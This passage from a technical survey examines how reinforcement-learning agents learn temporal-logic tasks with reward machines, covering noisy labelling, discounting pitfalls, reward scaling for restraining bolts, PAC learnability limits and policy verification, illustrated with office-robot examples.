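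5. The agent trains with this machine, using independent belief updating. If its beliefs at the end of episodes differ too much from the true outcomes, the program learns a new machine.

The 2026 version uses neural networks instead of tables for the policy. Parać and colleagues tested it on the office tasks, adding noise to the sensors that detect the first events the agent needs. On the coffee task and the coffee-and-mail task, agents with a learned machine did as well as agents with a perfect hand-written one at every noise level, but took longer to train. When the agent had to visit four places in order, performance fell at the noisiest level because of one difficult set of maps. An older method that trusts every label learned all three tasks when the labels were perfect, but did much worse with noise. Recurrent networks without a machine did not solve any of the three reliably.

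Prob-IRM works less well on longer tasks. At a sensor reliability of 0.8, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four and mostly failed with five. The program needs some traces without errors, and these become exponentially rarer as the number of events grows. If the agent visits each of five places once and each report has a 0.8 probability of being correct, only 0.8⁵, or about a third, of the sampled traces include all five visits.

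When the sensors for coffee, decorations and the office were all noisy, agents with a learned reward machine outperformed agents with the perfect, hand-written one. The software ends an episode once the belief that the machine is in a final state reaches one half, and small probabilities of false coffee and office reports raise this belief over the episode. The belief grew more slowly with the learned machine, so fewer episodes ended early.

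The most realistic test replaced the simulated sensors with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. Their average F1 scores (1 is perfect, and both missed and false reports lower the score) were 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. Agents with a learned machine did only slightly worse than agents with the perfect one, but neither group learned to do the errand as well as possible. Better detectors would probably have helped more than a better machine.

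Prob-IRM also requires the reliability of each sensor and the true outcome of each episode. Somebody must therefore be able to recognise success, even if they cannot list the steps that lead to it. The learned reward machine may also leave out a step that the building makes unavoidable. If the only way into the office leads past the coffee machine, the simplest reward machine that fits the data rewards reaching the office and ignores coffee. In a building with a second entrance, it would reward the agent for arriving without coffee.

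Basing the agent's training reward on the belief creates a further risk. The agent receives any increase in the probability of success, minus any increase in the probability of failure. Suppose it has coffee and is standing in a cell where the office sensor always fires wrongly. The first report raises the belief in success to 0.48 and the second to 0.73, so the agent can collect a total reward of 0.73 by standing still. Parać and colleagues acknowledge that repeated reports inflate the belief. In their example, staying in one cell raises the belief that the agent has coffee from 0.65 to 0.96. They report that this had little practical effect in their experiments.

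### Conditions on raw observations

The designer can also do without a separate labelling function. In the symbolic reward machines proposed by Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, each transition has a condition on the observation itself. If a room occupies one square of the floor plan, the condition for being in it might be

5 ≤ x < 6 ∧ 5 ≤ y < 6

A designer who writes these conditions by hand needs the same knowledge as before. Given the same random seed, Krug and Neider's version of QRM for symbolic machines produced exactly the same results as QRM with a labelling function.

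The other algorithm, LSRM, learns the machine and can also learn the conditions. It starts with a single-state machine and compares the reward this machine predicts with the reward from the environment. When the two differ, it stores the episode as a counterexample. A constraint solver then finds the machine with the fewest states that reproduces every reward in the stored episodes, and training starts again. The designer supplies either a list of possible conditions or a template for them, such as a box with unknown limits for each coordinate.

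Krug and Neider tested LSRM on an office floor where the robot had to visit two rooms and return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. When the robot's position was a grid cell, the algorithm learned an optimal policy and a machine that gave the right reward in every possible episode. With continuous positions, the learned limits for the first room were wrong by at most about 0.002 of a cell's width. The policy was good but not optimal, even when the agent had the correct machine from the start, so the remaining weakness seems to lie in training the neural network. A deep Q-learning agent without a machine did poorly on these tasks even though it received the last 100 observations.

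*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) also covers the case where both the reward machine and the labelling function are unknown, in environments with finitely many states. In LSRM, the template must be able to express the true conditions. A box works for a position or a speed, but no manageable box over the pixels of a camera image would describe a cup of coffee.

LSRM also relies on exact rewards. The solver has to reproduce every stored reward, so a single random error can force it to add states or leave it without a solution. If the error is systematic, the algorithm will learn it as part of the task. For example, if the environment rewards the agent for visiting the coffee poster, the learned condition will include the poster's coordinates. A person who compares the condition with the floor plan could notice that there is no coffee machine there.

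## What training guarantees and what it does not

Even if every label is correct, a trained agent may not do what the specification requires. The policy with the highest return may not be the one most likely to satisfy the specification, or training may stop before it finds the best policy. The agent may also work in a different building from the one where it trained.

### A quick gamble and a slow certainty

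Suppose a robot can deliver coffee by two routes. On the slippery one, it delivers on the third step with probability 0.9, and otherwise falls and never delivers. On the other route it always delivers, but only on the 21st step. With a reward of 1 for delivery and γ = 0.9, the routes are worth

0.9 × 0.9² = 0.729 and 1 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

An agent that maximises its return takes the slippery route and fails in one episode in ten, although it could satisfy the formula every time. More training would not help, because this policy is already optimal for the reward.

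Discounting has the same effect as a random cut-off. If each episode had a 10 per cent chance of ending after every step, the robot would complete the long route with the same probability of 0.12. The long route is the better choice only if γ exceeds 0.9^(1/18), or about 0.994. If the slippery route succeeded 99 per cent of the time, γ would have to exceed 0.9994. The right value of γ depends on probabilities the designer usually doesn't know.

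Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no discount factor works for every environment. An office version of their argument has a door that opens with probability q at each step. An agent that waits there will get in eventually, with probability 1. It could also try a side entrance, which lets it in at once with probability 0.5 and otherwise locks it out for good. Waiting is worth

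q / (1 − γ(1 − q))

For q = 0.01, waiting is worth 0.09 with γ = 0.9 and 0.91 with γ = 0.999, so the larger discount factor solves the problem. But for q = 0.0001, waiting is worth only 0.09 with γ = 0.999, and the agent gambles on the side entrance again. A more elaborate reward machine would not help, because the proof covers any reward that depends on the history. According to Alur and colleagues, the argument also works for rules that something must never happen.

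### How large the specification's reward must be

An agent with a restraining bolt also has its own task reward, which may conflict with the bolt's. The authority needs to know more than the order of magnitude of the agent's rewards to scale its own, although De Giacomo and colleagues write that this is all it needs. They leave the choice of scale outside the scope of their paper.

Let T be a policy's expected task return. Let G be the expected discount at the moment when the policy satisfies the specification, counting 0 for episodes in which it never does. If satisfying the specification earns r once, the policy's total return is T + rG. When G is larger for a compliant policy than for a disobedient one, the compliant policy is better if

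r > (T_disobey − T_comply) / (G_comply − G_disobey)

Suppose the robot earns 10 for each delivery, plus r if it has broken nothing on the way. A shortcut through a display of vases takes three steps and always breaks one, while the way round takes 12 steps and breaks none. The shortcut has a task return of 8.1 and a G of 0, and the way round has a task return of 3.14 and a G of 0.314, so r must exceed 15.8 for the way round to have the higher total return. On a floor where the way round takes 32 steps, r must exceed 202. The delivery reward is 10 on both floors, so the authority needs to know the floor plan as well as the reward to choose r.

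If the shortcut breaks a vase in only 5 per cent of episodes, G is 0.77 for the shortcut, which is more than for the way round. A larger r then makes the shortcut more attractive, so no positive r is large enough to make the way round better. A penalty for breaking a vase would work, but it must exceed about 110 if the breakage happens on the second step and the robot still delivers. With a breakage rate of 0.5 per cent, it must exceed about 1,100. The designer therefore needs to estimate how often the shortcut causes damage. Rewarding every compliant step instead can let an agent get more reward by delaying, as it did for Neufeld and colleagues' merchant.

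Suppose task returns differ by at most D between policies, and the best compliant policy has a G at least Δ higher than any policy the designer wants to rule out. Then any r above D/Δ is sufficient. If task rewards lie between 0 and R, the designer can calculate that D is at most R/(1 − γ). But the designer does not know Δ, which depends on the available routes and their risks.

Setting r very high to be safe makes learning harder. If the agent satisfies the specification in 90 per cent of episodes and r is 1,000, the return has a standard deviation of about 300, ignoring discounting. To detect a difference of 1 in the task returns of two equally compliant policies, the agent would need to average over roughly 90,000 episodes.

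### Discounting only the steps that earn a reward

Eventual discounting removes the penalty for slow success by applying the discount factor only when the agent achieves something. Alur and colleagues describe a scheme of this kind, proposed by Hahn and colleagues in 2020, that sets the discount factor to 1 at every step without a reward. The certain coffee route is then worth 1 and the slippery one 0.9, and waiting at the slow door is worth 1 for any positive q.

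For a task without an end, eventual discounting sets the discount by the number of successes so far. With ordinary discounting, the guard robot from the earlier example stood at the entrance until its battery died instead of patrolling. With eventual discounting and γ = 0.9, patrolling forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, and standing at the entrance for 50 steps is worth 9.95, so patrolling is better, but only slightly.

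The margin disappears if the patrol has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down before its first visit. Patrolling is then worth 9.9, and the agent again prefers to stand still, although standing still never satisfies the specification. With γ = 0.99, patrolling is worth 99 and standing still about 39.5. So γ still has to be close enough to 1, and how close depends on how many visits a failing policy can make before it fails.

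Alur and colleagues find the same drawback in two related methods. One ends the run with a small probability after each visit to an accepting state, and the other uses a smaller discount factor in accepting states than elsewhere. Both give the right optimal policies if their parameters are close enough to 1, but how close depends on the unknown transition probabilities. In practice, designers pick a large default value.

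If delay no longer lowers an action's value, actions can also tie. In the three-cell corridor, an agent holding coffee in the middle cell can go right and deliver it, for a value of 1. Going left also has a value of 1, because the agent can still deliver later. Q-learning usually chooses an action with the highest value, so the agent could go left every time and never deliver. A small discount on every step would break the tie but bring back the preference for quick gambles.

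### Averaging the reward over an endless run

A designer can avoid discounting by using the average reward per step. For the coffee errand, the run continues after the delivery, and the reward machine gives 1 at every step from then on. Over an infinite run, the average equals the probability that the robot ever delivers, however long it takes. For a rule such as "never break a decoration", the machine gives 1 at every step until a violation and 0 afterwards. Alur and colleagues prove that the optimal policies for these machines are the right ones in every environment.

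They also prove that no single machine can do this for "keep returning to the entrance" if it reads only events, because a risky plan that visits the entrance often can earn more than a plan that is certain to keep returning but visits rarely. The translation in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* avoids this problem by letting the machine also read the environment's states and the agent's actions.

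That machine identifies sets of product states and prescribes one action for each state. As long as the agent follows those actions, it stays in the set and keeps satisfying the formula. An agent that does this eventually receives a reward of 1 at every step, even if it passes the entrance only once in a thousand steps, so frequent visits have no advantage over rare ones. However, the designer needs a separate machine for each building, whereas the original formula applies to all of them.

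### Why no fixed number of steps is enough

Q-learning's convergence theorem, which also covers CRM, guarantees an optimal policy in the limit but does not bound how long the agent takes to find it. A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee is stronger. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and after N samples the algorithm must return a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

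Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL formula has such an algorithm if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a trace satisfies it. "Deliver coffee within 20 steps" is finitary, but "Deliver coffee eventually" is not, because however many steps pass without a delivery, the agent might still make one. "Never break a decoration" is not finitary either.

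The argument uses two environments that look the same until something rare happens. In one building, for example, an office door has two buttons. A press usually does nothing, but with probability p, pressing the first button opens the door and pressing the second locks it forever. In another building, the buttons are swapped. The agent has to learn to press the correct button until the door opens, which satisfies "eventually reach the office" with probability 1.

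An agent that has only seen presses with no effect cannot tell which building it is in. Switching between buttons does not help, since any policy's success probabilities in the two buildings add up to 1. So in at least one building, the agent ends up with a bad policy at least half the time. The chance of seeing no effect in N presses is (1 − p)^N, which means that

½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, and therefore N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

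For δ = 0.1, the agent needs at least 161 presses if p is 0.01 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. No fixed number of samples is enough for every p. Yang and colleagues show how to construct such a pair of environments for every formula that is not finitary. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for "always" rules, and say a modified proof covers "eventually".

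The buttons also show why discounted rewards are easier to learn. With γ = 0.9 and p at one in a million, the right button has a value of only about 0.00001. A robot that presses the wrong one is therefore within almost any tolerance of the optimum, so it can satisfy the PAC guarantee and never get into the office.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on the two-button problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. They measured how often each algorithm found a policy within 0.1 of the best. For every p, the success rate rose towards 1 as the number of samples grew. Smaller values of p required far more samples, so someone who doesn't know p cannot tell how long to train.

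### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

The simplest way to get a PAC guarantee is to set a deadline. If every episode lasts at most 100 steps, an LTLf formula about the episode is finitary. But the deadline changes the task. If each press of the right button has a one in a million chance of opening the office door, even the best policy has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it within 100 presses, so an algorithm can be close enough to optimal to meet its guarantee without learning which button is right.

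A designer may instead know the smallest probability any possible transition can have. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues (2014) that gives a PAC guarantee under this assumption. If every possible effect of a button has a probability of at least 0.01, 459 presses without a given effect rule it out with 99 per cent confidence. But designers rarely know such a lower bound for a physical system, and the accidents they most want to prevent may be the rarest events.

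Knowing which transitions are possible can also be enough, even without their probabilities. In the button example, this knowledge immediately shows which button opens the door. Fu and Topcu (2014) proposed an algorithm that uses such knowledge. The number of samples it needs also depends on how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour.

Without any of these assumptions, an algorithm can still bound how far its policy is from the optimum. Yang and colleagues describe one by Ashok and colleagues (2019) that returns a policy and such a bound when its time runs out. In the worst case the bound is 1, which means the policy may never succeed even if a perfect one exists.

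Average rewards can express "never break a decoration", which has no PAC algorithm, so using them does not restore the PAC guarantee. But *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that an agent can learn an optimal policy in the limit for any LTL or omega-regular task, which settled a question that Alur and colleagues had left open in 2021. Its algorithm approximately solves a sequence of discounted problems, and the proof needs no special assumptions about the environment. The agent still cannot tell when its current policy is good enough.

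### How trained agents compare with the optimum

Most of the recent experiments use neural networks, so even the convergence theorems for tabular algorithms do not apply. Guo and colleagues measured part of the resulting shortfall from optimal behavior in their 2026 benchmark, using LetterWorld, where a shortest-path algorithm can compute the fewest steps needed for a sequence of letters. On tasks with letters to avoid, all five methods they tested took more steps than necessary, including those that nearly always succeeded.

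Results also varied between training runs. On unfamiliar formulas for the robot arm, LTL2Action's violation rate was 53 per cent, plus or minus 34 percentage points over five runs. On a ZoneEnv task that required the agent to keep visiting two zones while avoiding two others, DeepLTL's rate was 34 per cent, plus or minus 13 percentage points. A designer who trains one agent may therefore get a much better or worse policy than the average suggests.

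Even if training converges, exploration can leave an agent with a policy that is more cautious than it needs to be after training. De Giacomo and colleagues trained their agents with Sarsa, which learns the value of a policy that includes random moves. With an exploration rate of 0.2 and four possible moves, an agent walking beside a row of decorations it should avoid has a 5 per cent chance per step of randomly stepping onto one, or about 40 per cent over ten steps. Sarsa may therefore learn a detour around the whole row, which is unnecessary once the agent stops making random moves.

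### Checking the policy before deployment

A designer can check a finished policy directly, without relying on a theorem about the algorithm that produced it. This requires the policy, the automaton for the specification, and a model of the environment that includes the labels. For a policy on a small grid, the check has three steps:

1. Fix the policy's action in every product state. No choices remain, so the product MDP becomes a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities.
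2. Find the groups of states that the chain can enter but never leave, and use the automaton to determine which of them satisfy the specification.
3. Solve a system of linear equations for the probability of ending up in a satisfying group.

Suppose the robot has to pass one decoration on its way to the office. At each attempt, it gets past with probability 0.95, stays where it is with probability 0.04 and breaks the decoration with probability 0.01. If x is its chance of delivering safely, then

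x = 0.95 + 0.04x

so x is about 0.990. Unlike learning, this calculation also gives an exact answer for specifications that are not finitary, because the transition probabilities are known.

The answer applies only to the model. If the real floor is more slippery, and the robot breaks the decoration with probability 0.03 and gets past with probability 0.93, x falls to 0.969. If the designer estimated the model from data with no accidents, the calculation gives x = 1. In a task that never ends, a tiny risk missing from the model can make failure certain even though the calculation shows certain success. A designer who works from data therefore has to assume a smallest possible probability, as in PAC learning, or allow for the highest plausible risk, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do with their shields.

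Combining an office of 108 cells with a four-state automaton gives only 432 product states, which a computer can check almost instantly. A robot arm with continuous positions has infinitely many states. To prove anything about a neural-network policy for the arm, the designer has to divide the positions into finitely many regions and account for every action the network might choose in each.

The experiments with restraining bolts and specification-conditioned policies relied on tests instead. De Giacomo and colleagues reported the scores of trained policies in simulation. Guo and colleagues ran each policy for 100 episodes per test. As with the 100 accident-free moves in the shield example, a policy with no violations in 100 episodes could still have a violation rate of 3 per cent per episode. A policy with a rate of 0.1 per cent has a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 episodes without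 a violation, but a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation over 1,000 episodes.

Tests in a simulator also require the simulator to resemble the agent's working environment. De Giacomo and colleagues assume that theirs reproduces everything relevant to the task, and that the bolt's simulated sensors correspond to real ones. They write that, with enough training, the policy will in general satisfy the bolt's specifications in the real world, but their conclusion offers no such guarantee. The bolt must stay connected during deployment because the policy still needs the automaton's state as an input.

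Guo and colleagues also changed the setting after training, by testing policies that had trained alone in teams of robots. Even when each robot had its own instructions, GenZ-LTL completed the joint task in only 80 per cent of episodes and violated it in 6 per cent. With a single robot in ZoneEnv, it had succeeded in at least 96 per cent and violated the formula in about 1 per cent. Some decline is expected because every robot has to succeed. But two independent robots with success rates of 96 per cent would both succeed in about 92 per cent of episodes, so the change of setting or the different instructions probably caused part of the drop.
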